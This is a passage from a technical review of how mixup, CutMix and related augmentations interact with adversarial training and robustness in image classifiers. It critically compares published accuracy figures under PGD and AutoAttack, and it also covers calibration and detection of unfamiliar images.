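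Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that classical augmentation, which included mirroring, made CIFAR networks harder to attack. In the vein network, however, mirroring alone made attacks much easier and lowered clean accuracy. Rotation also lowered the vein network's accuracy under PGD attack, to 18.77%, while shifting the image left it almost unchanged at 30.23%. Simple alterations may help only when they produce images that could really occur. A mirrored cat is as plausible as the original, but a scanner will probably never record the mirror image of a hand's veins from that hand.

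### Mixing images at test time

A network can also mix images when it makes its predictions. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, blended each incoming picture x with other, unaltered pictures s and averaged the results:

F_MI(x) = average over s of F( λ·x + (1 − λ)·s )

If an incoming picture contains a perturbation δ, blending the picture at weight λ with another image reduces the perturbation to λδ. At λ = 0.5, a change of 8/255 becomes 4/255. Pang and colleagues reported that this blending improved the robustness of mixup-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

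Blending shrinks the picture's own content by the same factor as the perturbation, which limits the benefit of a smaller perturbation. If F were exactly linear between images, its output for the blend would be λ·F(x + δ) + (1 − λ)·F(s). The perturbation would have the same effect relative to the picture as before, and averaging over s would only add a constant. Any protection therefore has to come from F's nonlinear behaviour.

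There is another way for the measured robustness to rise. An attack that follows the gradient of F at the unblended picture optimises a function that the defence no longer uses. Its perturbations can fail for that reason alone, although others would succeed. An adaptive attacker draws several partners s at every step, computes the gradient of the loss for each blend and averages the gradients:

g = average over s of ∇ₓ L( F( λ·x + (1 − λ)·s ), y )

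The attacker does not need to know which partners the defence will draw, because a perturbation that works for most partners will usually work for the next random selection.

Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including Mixup Inference, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They circumvented all thirteen, although the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They concluded mainly that an attack must be tailored to the particular defence, and that simple attacks on the right objective often work better than complicated ones. For Mixup Inference, the attack's objective should include the blending step. Robustness claims for any method with a random step at test time likewise need to be tested with attacks that account for that step.

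### Changes without a norm limit

Mixing methods do better against visible changes that are not optimized to cause errors. Yun and colleagues counted how often a network shown 50,000 mixtures of two ImageNet pictures answered with a class that belonged to neither. Mixup and CutMix reduced these errors, while Cutout made almost no difference. CutMix helped even on mixup-style blends, which had not appeared in its training. In the vein benchmark, Li and colleagues covered up to half of each picture with a square. Networks trained with Cutout, CutMix or PuzzleMix lost accuracy much more slowly than the others as the square grew.

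These tests resemble the training images more closely than PGD perturbations do. Cutout and CutMix both hide part of the image during training, so an image with a hidden square is similar to what the network saw in training. The positions of the squares also do not depend on the network. An attacker who tried many positions and kept the most harmful one would lower accuracy further on the same images, and neither test measures that.

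Naturally difficult photographs are further from the training data. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and found that existing augmentation methods hardly improved accuracy on it. These photographs contain no computed perturbation, so gradient masking cannot affect the result.

Small gains on ImageNet-A can be misleading, though. Its creators selected pictures that one ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network scores close to zero. Another network that is no better overall will get some of them right because it makes different mistakes. A ResNet-50 trained with mixed images can therefore gain a few points without being more robust. Comparing only networks that weren't used to select the pictures avoids this problem.

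ImageNet-A contains difficult pictures but does not simulate an opponent who adapts, such as someone who alters a prohibited picture to get it past an automatic content moderation filter. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) imitated such alterations in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. They changed ImageNet pictures drastically, for instance by overlaying them with other images or visual patterns, while keeping the original content recognisable to a person. They evaluated 33 pretrained networks on the results. They also trained new networks on some of the obfuscations, with various augmentations, and tested them on the rest.

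Holding back whole types of obfuscation is especially important when testing mixing methods. An overlay of another picture resembles mixup's training images, and a patterned overlay resembles PixMix's, so success on these is weak evidence that a filter will handle obfuscations its developers did not foresee. A fair comparison has to withhold the obfuscations that resemble each method's own mixtures, which differ between mixup, CutMix and PixMix.

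## Mixing combined with adversarial training

Mixing alone leaves a network vulnerable to PGD, but it might still improve adversarial training, which produces robustness that carries over poorly to new images. Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* that an adversarially trained network can resist the attack used in its training on nearly all CIFAR-10 training images, while leading networks at the time typically stayed below 50% on test images. Blended images would give such a network more to learn from. Combining the two methods requires deciding whether to run the attack before or after blending, and how to label the result.

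### Attacking the images before blending them

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, run PGD on each training image with its own label and then apply mixup to the attacked images, blending the labels as usual:

x̃ = λ·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + (1 − λ)·(xⱼ + δⱼ)

Here δᵢ and δⱼ are the perturbations that PGD finds. The program also blends the unperturbed images and minimises the average of the two losses. A second version uses Manifold Mixup instead of mixup.

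Lamb and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. All attacks use the same L-infinity limit.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.57 | 43.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| mixup | 96.75 | 67.37 | 7.25 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training | 87.68 | 58.13 | 49.03 | 45.13 |
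| Interpolated, with mixup | 93.55 | 66.17 | 50.12 | 45.11 |
| Interpolated, with Manifold Mixup | 93.52 | 64.82 | 49.92 | 44.82 |

Interpolation recovered almost six points of clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was eight points higher under FGSM, one point higher under seven-step PGD, and the same under 20-step PGD, so the benefit is in clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy sometimes fell. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the mixup version raised a Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 93.86% to 96.53% but lowered its accuracy under the 20-step attack from 46.53% to 41.60%. The Manifold Mixup version reached 47.21% under the same attack.

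Lamb and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, but they checked for gradient masking. Attacks prepared on another network did less damage than white-box attacks, 1,000 PGD steps found hardly more errors than 100, and attacks with a limit of 50/255 succeeded on every image. They also varied the attack size on a ResNet-18. At 2/255, robust accuracy was 74.4% with mixup and 71.5% with plain adversarial training. At 10/255, it was 21.5% with mixup and 25.3% without. Interpolation therefore improved robustness to perturbations much smaller than those in training but reduced it for larger ones.

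### Blending towards a point beyond the attack

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, use no second photograph. They blend each image with a more strongly attacked version of itself. If PGD finds the perturbation δ, the far end of the blend is the adversarial vertex,

x_av = x + γ·δ, with γ ≥ 1

and the training example is

x̂ = α·x + (1 − α)·x_av

ŷ = α·φ(y, λ₁) + (1 − α)·φ(y, λ₂)

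The program draws α uniformly between 0 and 1. With γ = 2 and a training limit of 8/255, the vertex can lie 16/255 from the original, so half of the blends may exceed the limit. The function φ(y, λ) gives the correct class probability λ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Images closer to the vertex get softer labels. For example, in a ten-class problem with λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the correct class gets 0.75 and each other class about 0.028.

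Lee and colleagues justify the soft labels with a model in which an image has one reliable feature and d weak ones. In a small training set, c of the weak features look as reliable as the strong one by chance. Adversarial training then drives the weights of the other d − c weak features to zero. On new data, however, the classifier's score varies least when each of them has the weight

c / (cd + 2c + 1)

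where all weights add up to 1. For d = 100 and c = 10, this is 0.0098 each, so the 90 features that adversarial training discards should carry 88% of the total weight. Lee and colleagues call this mistake adversarial feature overfitting, and they use soft labels to keep the weights from reaching zero. But the calculation minimises only the variance of the score. Weak features also separate the classes less, which makes them easier for an attacker to reverse, so the 88% is not a recommendation for a real network.

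They report better robust accuracy and a smaller loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. The paper appeared in March 2020, the same month as AutoAttack.

### Giving the attack's target a share of the label

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, reverse the order of Lamb and colleagues. Their method, M-TLAT, first blends two images and then takes one FGSM step towards a randomly chosen class t:

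x̃ = x_mix − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_mix, t))

ỹ = (1 − ε)·y_mix + ε·t

If the blend is 70% dog and 30% cat, the target is "truck" and ε is 0.02, the label becomes 0.686 dog, 0.294 cat and 0.02 truck. Laugros and colleagues wanted the label to include the truck because the perturbation adds non-robust features of one. The truck's share is somewhat arbitrary, though, because the same ε also sets the size of the pixel change. This works only because pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a 0–255 scale, the same perturbation would have a size of 5.1, which cannot be a share of a label.

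Laugros and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with ε between 0 and 0.025. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the 73.3% from ordinary training. Under ten-step PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.04 (about 10/255), it kept 8% of its clean accuracy, or about 6% robust accuracy. A model trained with Interpolated Adversarial Training kept 1% in the same test. Laugros and colleagues prefer to blend images before attacking them, but the two methods also label their images differently, so the order may not be the cause of the gap.

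Mixup contributed nothing to the robustness against PGD. A network trained with targeted labels but without mixup kept 10% of its clean accuracy under the attack, slightly more than with the full method, and a network trained with mixup alone kept none. Mixup did restore clean accuracy, which had fallen to 69.4% without it. It also raised the share of clean accuracy that the network kept in fog from 15% to 59%.

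Laugros and colleagues also report that M-TLAT lost almost no accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 perturbation. PGD fooled the same network on most images, so the Carlini-Wagner search probably failed. They did not test the network with AutoAttack.

### Running PGD through the blend

Bunk and colleagues make blending part of the attack. Their program searches for

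max over δᵢ, δⱼ and λ of L(θ, λ·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + (1 − λ)·(xⱼ + δⱼ), ỹ)

and trains the network on the result. At each step, the gradient passes back through the blend to both source images and to the mixing weight, which stays between 0.65 and 1. The search thus looks for the point between two images where the prediction departs most from the blended label.

They compared this with simpler combinations on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column comes from a reduced version of AutoAttack, but the full version changed the last network's result by only 0.1 points.

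| Training method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.3 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
| Blend, then attack | 78.5 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| Attack, then blend | 82.5 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| Adversarially Optimized Mixup | 79.8 | 54.0 | 48.7 |

PGD results overstate the benefit of methods with blended labels, even when the attack takes 100 steps. Blending before the attack raised accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD but lowered it by 0.2 under AutoAttack. The lead of Adversarially Optimized Mixup fell from 4.2 points under PGD to 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. With a larger Wide ResNet, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.99% to 52.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.20% to 85.11%.

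The "attack, then blend" row differs from Interpolated Adversarial Training because Bunk and colleagues left out the loss on blended clean images. Clean accuracy did not rise without that loss, so training on blended clean images may explain much of the gain that Lamb and colleagues found.

Bunk and colleagues attribute their method's gain to the larger region that the attack can explore, but the region is larger only if the attack can also change λ. With λ fixed, the blend changes by λ·δᵢ + (1 − λ)·δⱼ. This is a weighted average of two changes of at most 8/255, so it is also at most 8/255, and attacking the finished blend can reach exactly the same images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 28.5% for blending before the attack, 29.2% for a version with fixed λ and 29.1% for the full method. A larger region therefore can't explain the fixed-λ version's small gain.

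### Robust overfitting

The gap that Bunk and colleagues described opens during training, usually soon after the learning rate drops. Robust accuracy on test images begins to fall while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. Clean accuracy continues to improve on both sets, so a researcher who watches only that will not notice the overfitting.

The usual remedy for declining robust accuracy during adversarial training is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Earlier researchers added Cutout or mixup to adversarial training and found no gain over early stopping alone. These augmentations slowed the decline but did not raise the best robust accuracy reached during training.

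Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), made use of that slower decline by keeping a running average of the network's weights, as AdAutoMix does for its teacher, and predicting with the averaged weights at test time. Each training step keeps 99.9% of the old average, so the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or ten epochs at their batch size. If robust accuracy stays level during those epochs, the average combines equally good networks that make different mistakes, instead of the worse and worse networks it would include if accuracy were falling.

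CutMix keeps robust accuracy level during training. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one CutMix run without weight averaging. Each had a robust accuracy of about 53%, but of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot got an average of 888 wrong that the other two both got right. Weight averaging can exploit such differences much as a vote among several networks would.

### What CutMix adds and what averaging adds

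The comparison below uses CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and an L-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255. Every network was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss is the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The test combined gradient attacks from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, and its results on CIFAR-10 agree with those of full AutoAttack to within about 0.1 points.

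With random crops, robust accuracy was 53.66% without averaging and 54.44% with it. With CutMix, it was about 53% without averaging and 57.50% with it. Averaging alone therefore gained 0.8 points and CutMix alone gained nothing, but together they gained almost 4 points. This is unlikely to be chance, because ten repeated runs varied by only 0.39 points with crops and 0.24 with CutMix.

Mixup with weight averaging beat crops by only 0.91 points. It worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends are close to one of the originals, and got worse as α increased. CutMix and Cutout worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine local detail, while a patch preserves it both inside and outside its edge. Adversarial training is already hard for a network to fit, and heavily blended images may make it too hard.

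The effect of CutMix with averaging also depends on network size. On a ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%. On a 70-layer Wide ResNet, which has over seven times as many parameters as the 28-layer one, it improved both measures.

### Generated images and the 2021 record

CutMix can only rearrange the training set. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) measured how close mixed and generated images come to images outside the training set. They used a measure of visual similarity to find each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and other images of the same kind. The nearest neighbour was a test image for 0.3% of mixup images, 4.5% of CutMix images and 20% of images from a diffusion model. An ideal source of new images would produce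 images whose nearest neighbour is a test image as often as a training image. The diffusion model came close, since the nearest neighbour was a training image for 22% of its images.

The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. Rebuffi and colleagues generated five million images, kept the 100,000 per class that an ordinary classifier labelled with the highest confidence, and added them to adversarial training at a ratio of seven generated images to three originals. They did not blend the pixels of generated and original images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with weight averaging throughout.

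| Training images | 28 layers, clean | 28 layers, robust | 70 layers, clean | 70 layers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 84.32 | 54.44 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| CutMix | 86.22 | 57.50 | 87.25 | 60.07 |
| Generated images | 85.97 | 60.73 | 86.94 | 63.58 |
| Generated images and CutMix | 87.33 | 60.73 | 88.54 | 64.20 |

The 64.20% in the last row was a record in 2021 for networks without outside data. Most of the gain over crops came from the generated images. With those in the training set, CutMix added 0.62 points to the larger network's robust accuracy and nothing to the smaller one's, though it still improved clean accuracy in both. The comparison slightly favours generated images because networks with added data trained for 800 epochs and the others for 400.

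Real photographs had a similar effect. With 500,000 images from an outside collection, CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% and raised the larger one's from 65.88% to 66.56%. CutMix seems to help most when data are scarce, and only large networks seem to benefit from it when data are plentiful.

The gain depended heavily on the quality of the generator. For the 28-layer network, images from the diffusion model improved robust accuracy by 6.29 points, while images from two older kinds of generative model improved it by 1.55 and 1.07 points. Only the diffusion images prevented robust overfitting.

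Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the record. Rebuffi and colleagues ran all four parts of AutoAttack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no errors that the other three had missed. Accuracy also fell steadily as the perturbation limit grew.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses diffusion models in this way, as a supplement to adversarial training.

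### Why CutMix hurt in another training recipe

In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) got a very different result when they replaced their basic augmentation with CutMix or mixup. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with GAMA, a strong gradient attack, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

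| Augmentation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.32 | 43.20 |
| Crops and mirroring | 82.41 | 50.00 |
| Cutout | 82.38 | 50.14 |
| mixup | 79.08 | 45.07 |
| CutMix | 79.03 | 41.57 |
| CutMix, adjusted network and training | 82.01 | 47.65 |

CutMix lowered robust accuracy by more than eight points here. The small network can't be the whole reason, because Rebuffi and colleagues gained almost two points with CutMix on a ResNet-18. The recipe of Addepalli and colleagues also includes weight averaging, so a lack of it can't explain the drop.

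The length and settings of training probably matter more. Addepalli and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and Rebuffi and colleagues for 400. The shorter recipe showed almost no robust overfitting to begin with, as robust accuracy at the end of training was within 0.1 points of its best value. CutMix therefore had little overfitting to prevent, while the harder images still slowed learning. In the last row of the table, a different activation function and other changes to the recipe recovered six of the lost points without removing CutMix, which supports this explanation.

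Addepalli and colleagues argue that a mismatch between augmented and test images can weaken adversarial training. Attacks change pixels, so a network that learns to resist them on heavily altered images may not resist them on ordinary ones. Their method, DAJAT, trains the network on a lightly altered and a heavily altered version of each image. Each version has its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal responses to a standard range. At test time, the network uses only the layers for lightly altered images. DAJAT also adds the consistency penalty from AugMix.

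DAJAT needs the separate layers. With three complex versions per image, made with a set of photo operations called AutoAugment, robust accuracy was 51.81% with separate layers and 43.57% with shared ones. DAJAT also raised robust accuracy with CutMix and mixup, to 50.90% and 50.18%. But using crops and mirroring for both versions gave 51.30%, so mixing still brought no clear benefit. A separate test lists 49.88% for what seems to be the same setting, so differences of about a point in this comparison are not reliable.

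Weight averaging and separate layers may not be necessary either. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, found that augmentation can help by itself if its diversity and hardness are well chosen. Hardness is how much more difficult an augmentation makes the training images for the network. Increasing hardness reduces robust overfitting up to a point, beyond which the network learns too little.

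That account fits most of the results. CutMix helped in long training runs that would otherwise have overfitted but hurt in a short run that did not overfit. Large values of α made mixup worse. Generated images add diversity without making each picture much harder, which may be why they helped both small and large networks. The account is less useful for prediction, because how hard the images should be depends on the network, the amount of data and the length of training, and researchers usually have to find the right level by trial and error.

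### Were the test attacks new to the network?

Testing a PGD-trained network with AutoAttack changes the search method but not the set of permitted changes to the image. Bunk and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues both test this way. Their AutoAttack results are good evidence that the measured robustness is real, but little evidence about attacks outside the 8/255 limit. Rebuffi and colleagues also report 80.38% robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 128/255, but the clean accuracies show that this came from a separate network, so we can't infer from it how the 64.20% network would do under an L2 attack.

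M-TLAT had a robust accuracy of only about 6% against an attack with more steps and a larger perturbation limit than in its training.

Training on several attacks is another way to prepare a classifier for new ones. A thesis on 3-Mix, a method that mixes images made by several attacks, reports an average attack success of 0.12, compared with 0.77 for mixup. Ordinary mixup doesn't train on attacked images, so the difference could come entirely from adversarial training. A fairer baseline would train on the same attacks without mixing the images.

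The 0.12 is evidence about unseen attacks only if the test attacks differ from those that produced the training images. Two gradient attacks with different names may search for adversarial images in nearly the same way, so a convincing test would exclude a whole family of attacks from training, such as all those that work without gradients. A low average can also include an attack that usually succeeds. If five attacks succeed on 2% of images and a sixth on 62%, the average is 0.12, but an attacker who can choose will use the sixth.

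## The cost in clean accuracy and in other properties

Mixing images without running an attack usually keeps clean accuracy about the same or raises it. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, using mixup and CutMix together raised a Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 94.61% to 96.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.43% to 82.16% on CIFAR-100. Training a network to resist norm-bounded attacks usually lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight points. Mixing has not removed this tradeoff, because networks trained only on mixed images remain easy to attack.

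### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d other features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

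With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Since x₁ alone gives 95% accuracy, a classifier can exceed that only by using the weak features.

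An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 hardly affects x₁, which is either 1 or −1, but can move the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.1% of the time.

A more sophisticated classifier cannot escape the problem. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class, so an attacked example is indistinguishable from an ordinary example of that class with the same x₁. Let a be the probability that the classifier sides with x₁ when the weak features come from the opposite class, and b the probability that it answers against both when they agree. Then

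clean error = 0.05·a + 0.95·b

robust accuracy ≤ 0.95·a + 0.05·b

Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. Using x₁ alone (a = 1, b = 0) gives 95% clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training finds this solution for a common type of linear classifier, provided that η is at least 4/√d. The limit follows from the data distribution, so more training data would not raise it.

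### What the conflict depends on

The conflict disappears with other numbers. If x₁ always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and be both perfectly accurate and robust. The size of the attack also matters. If the attacker can move each feature by only 0.015, half of η, the expected average of the weak features stays on the correct side of zero, and the actual average has the correct sign 93.3% of the time under attack. With 40,000 weak features instead of 10,000, that rises to 99.9%.

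The number of features an attacker can change also matters. Changing only 100 of the 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each shifts their average by 0.0006, which has almost no effect.

Tsipras and colleagues accept both points. They describe the trade-off as a property of the data and say that the right set of permitted changes depends on the application. Training on changes that a good classifier should ignore can even raise clean accuracy, as AdvMix did in smile classification. Adversarial training can also help when training data is scarce. On MNIST, it improved clean accuracy with few training images, but the benefit shrank and then reversed as the training set grew.

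Handwritten digits resemble the example, at least for linear classifiers. On MNIST, ordinary training gave weight even to features that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored features whose correlation was below a certain level. Ordinary training on just the well-correlated features produced a robust classifier without using any attacks in training. Adding the weaker features made it more accurate but less robust.

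For photographs, it is harder to judge whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. People seem to recognise them both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a classifier could too. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. Part of the current loss seems avoidable, since Rebuffi and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy by adding generated images and CutMix to adversarial training. But their best network still had much lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks.

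### When mixing itself lowers clean accuracy

Mixing lowers clean accuracy when it makes the training images too hard for the network to learn from usefully. This can happen when the mix is too strong, as with mixup at large values of α on ImageNet, or when the network is too small, as with CutMix in the adversarial training of a ResNet-18. Mixing also works poorly on some datasets, for instance when manifold intrusion adds contradictory labels.

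The same mixing method can help one training recipe and harm another. The pipeline in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* adds images from a diffusion model, repaints some pictures in the style of a randomly chosen painting, and applies random photo operations. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy a Wide ResNet gained or lost when its training also included mixup and CutMix.

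| Mixup and CutMix added to | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +1.96 | +4.73 | +6.31 |
| The stylised-image pipeline | −0.53 | −1.53 | −2.74 |

Accuracy on corrupted images also fell in the second case, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. The pipeline almost eliminated overfitting without mixing, so mixing could reduce it only slightly, while still making the images harder to classify. The same was true of the short recipe of Addepalli and colleagues.

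### Separate statistics for ordinary and altered images

Altered images can also lower clean accuracy through the batch normalisation layers that DAJAT kept separate. These layers subtract the average of each internal response over a batch and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a response averages 0 on ordinary images and 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A batch with equal numbers of each has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Using these shared statistics, the layer turns a typical ordinary response into (0 − 1)/1.41 = −0.71 and a typical attacked one into 0.71, whereas separate statistics would turn both into 0.

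Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, addressed this with AdvProp, which gives the network a second set of normalisation layers. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run PGD on a batch of ordinary images, using the second set of layers.
2. Pass the ordinary images through the main layers and the attacked images through the second set.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both groups share apart from the normalisation layers.

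The final network uses only the main layers. The second set of layers increased the parameter count during training by about 0.5% in EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the original EfficientNet family.

On ImageNet, AdvProp raised this network's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. Training a smaller network, EfficientNet-B3, only on images attacked with five-step PGD at an L-infinity limit of 4/255 lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Finishing that training on ordinary images recovered all but 0.2 points of the loss, which supports the idea that the mismatch between attacked and ordinary images caused much of it.

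Larger networks benefited more from AdvProp. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points, and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. Xie and colleagues reported the best of several attack strengths for each network, so the smallest gains may partly reflect that choice.

AdvProp also lowered EfficientNet-B7's mean corruption error from 59.4 to 52.9 and raised its accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A from 37.7% to 44.7%. These results do not contradict the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because AdvProp does not require the final network to withstand an attack, and no attacked image passes through the main normalisation layers during training.

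Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *MixProp*, replaced AdvProp's attacked images with mixup blends. They noted that AdvProp with five-step PGD needs seven times more passes through the network than ordinary training, whereas blending two images takes almost no computation. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | mixup | AdvProp | MixProp |
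|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 75.68 | 77.54 | 75.06 | 78.05 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | 77.08 | 78.62 | 76.70 | 79.74 |
| ImageNet-100, 18 layers | 83.40 | 84.10 | 83.76 | 84.58 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 layers | 84.84 | 84.92 | 86.18 | 85.64 |

AdvProp did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 but better than every other method tested on ImageNet-100 with the larger network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks focus a network on the labelled object, which helps in cluttered ImageNet pictures but not in CIFAR-100, where the object fills the frame. The datasets also differ in resolution, so this is only one possible explanation.

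MixProp beat plain mixup by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Separate normalisation may not explain the whole gain, because MixProp also trains on the unmixed images and plain mixup does not.

### Mixup as an added loss term

RegMixup, a 2022 method by Pinto and colleagues, also keeps the unmixed images but needs no second set of normalisation layers. It adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

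total loss = L(θ, x, y) + η · L(θ, x̃, ỹ)

Here x̃ and ỹ are the blended image and label, and η now sets the weight of the mixup term. The first term trains the network to be confident on ordinary images, while the second still penalises abrupt changes in its output between them.

The main benefit is lower calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists the following figures for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

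| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19 | 3.62 |
| mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 2.94 |

Mixup raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but calibration error rose more than fivefold. If softened labels made the network underconfident throughout, its average confidence would be about 57%, compared with 78% accuracy. RegMixup avoided the rise in calibration error but raised accuracy by only half a point. The networks came from different training projects, so different recipes could explain part of these gaps.

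### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier in use will receive images of objects that belong to none of its classes. A detector can flag these images using the network's confidence or its internal responses, without retraining. Researchers often assume that a more accurate network improves such a detector.

Krumpl and colleagues tested this assumption on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. They combined each network with 21 detectors and used eight collections of unfamiliar images. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random ImageNet image, so guessing scores 50%.

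Detection of unfamiliar images improved with clean accuracy up to 76.19%, the level reached by ordinary training, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below it had undergone adversarial training, which therefore tended to lower both clean accuracy and detection. The decline above it is weak on average, but Krumpl and colleagues name mixup and CutMix among its causes. Strong regularisation narrows the range of the network's highest class scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

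The choice of detector can matter as much as the training method. A simple detector that uses the highest class probability scored 90.7% at separating unfamiliar images from ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly, but only 67.7% with ImageNet pictures that it misclassified. GRAM, which uses statistics of responses throughout the network, scored 89.7% in both cases. For networks with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on such statistics or on distances between features.

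How the label is handled may also affect detection. PixMix keeps the original label, and it improved detection on CIFAR-100 in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. Mixing in distractors and blending two labels could therefore have opposite effects on detection, although the two studies used different datasets and detectors.

### Uneven effects across classes

Average accuracy can also hide much larger losses in some classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, cite earlier work in which random cropping raised average accuracy but substantially lowered it for some classes. They measured the same effect in adversarial training, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ten-step PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, or about 8/255.

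Adversarial training raised the average clean error from 20.87% to 32.18%. The standard deviation of the error across classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78 points. It also rose with corrected ImageNet labels, from 12.78 to 15.24, so labelling mistakes in the test set do not explain the increase. The spread grew by only about two points while the average error grew by about eleven, so most of the increase in error was common to many classes.

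Amerehi and Healy then added labels for the alterations. An attacked picture of a dog gets a label of 0.97 for "dog" and 0.03 for an extra output that represents the attack. The added labels reduced the clean error to 26.70% and the spread to 16.76 points, but both were still worse than with ordinary training. The error on corrupted images followed the same order, with 58.06% for ordinary training, 66.43% with the added labels and 71.41% for adversarial training.

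The added labels also seemed to make the network much more robust. Under 40-step PGD at a limit of 0.03, the error was 70.32% with plain adversarial training and 32.70% with the added labels. But 32.70% is only six points above that network's clean error, a suspiciously small gap for an attack of this size. PGD might raise the loss by shifting probability to the extra outputs without changing the predicted object. The result rests on PGD alone, so confirming it would require AutoAttack or an attack that targets only the object classes.

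### Limits on gains against corruption

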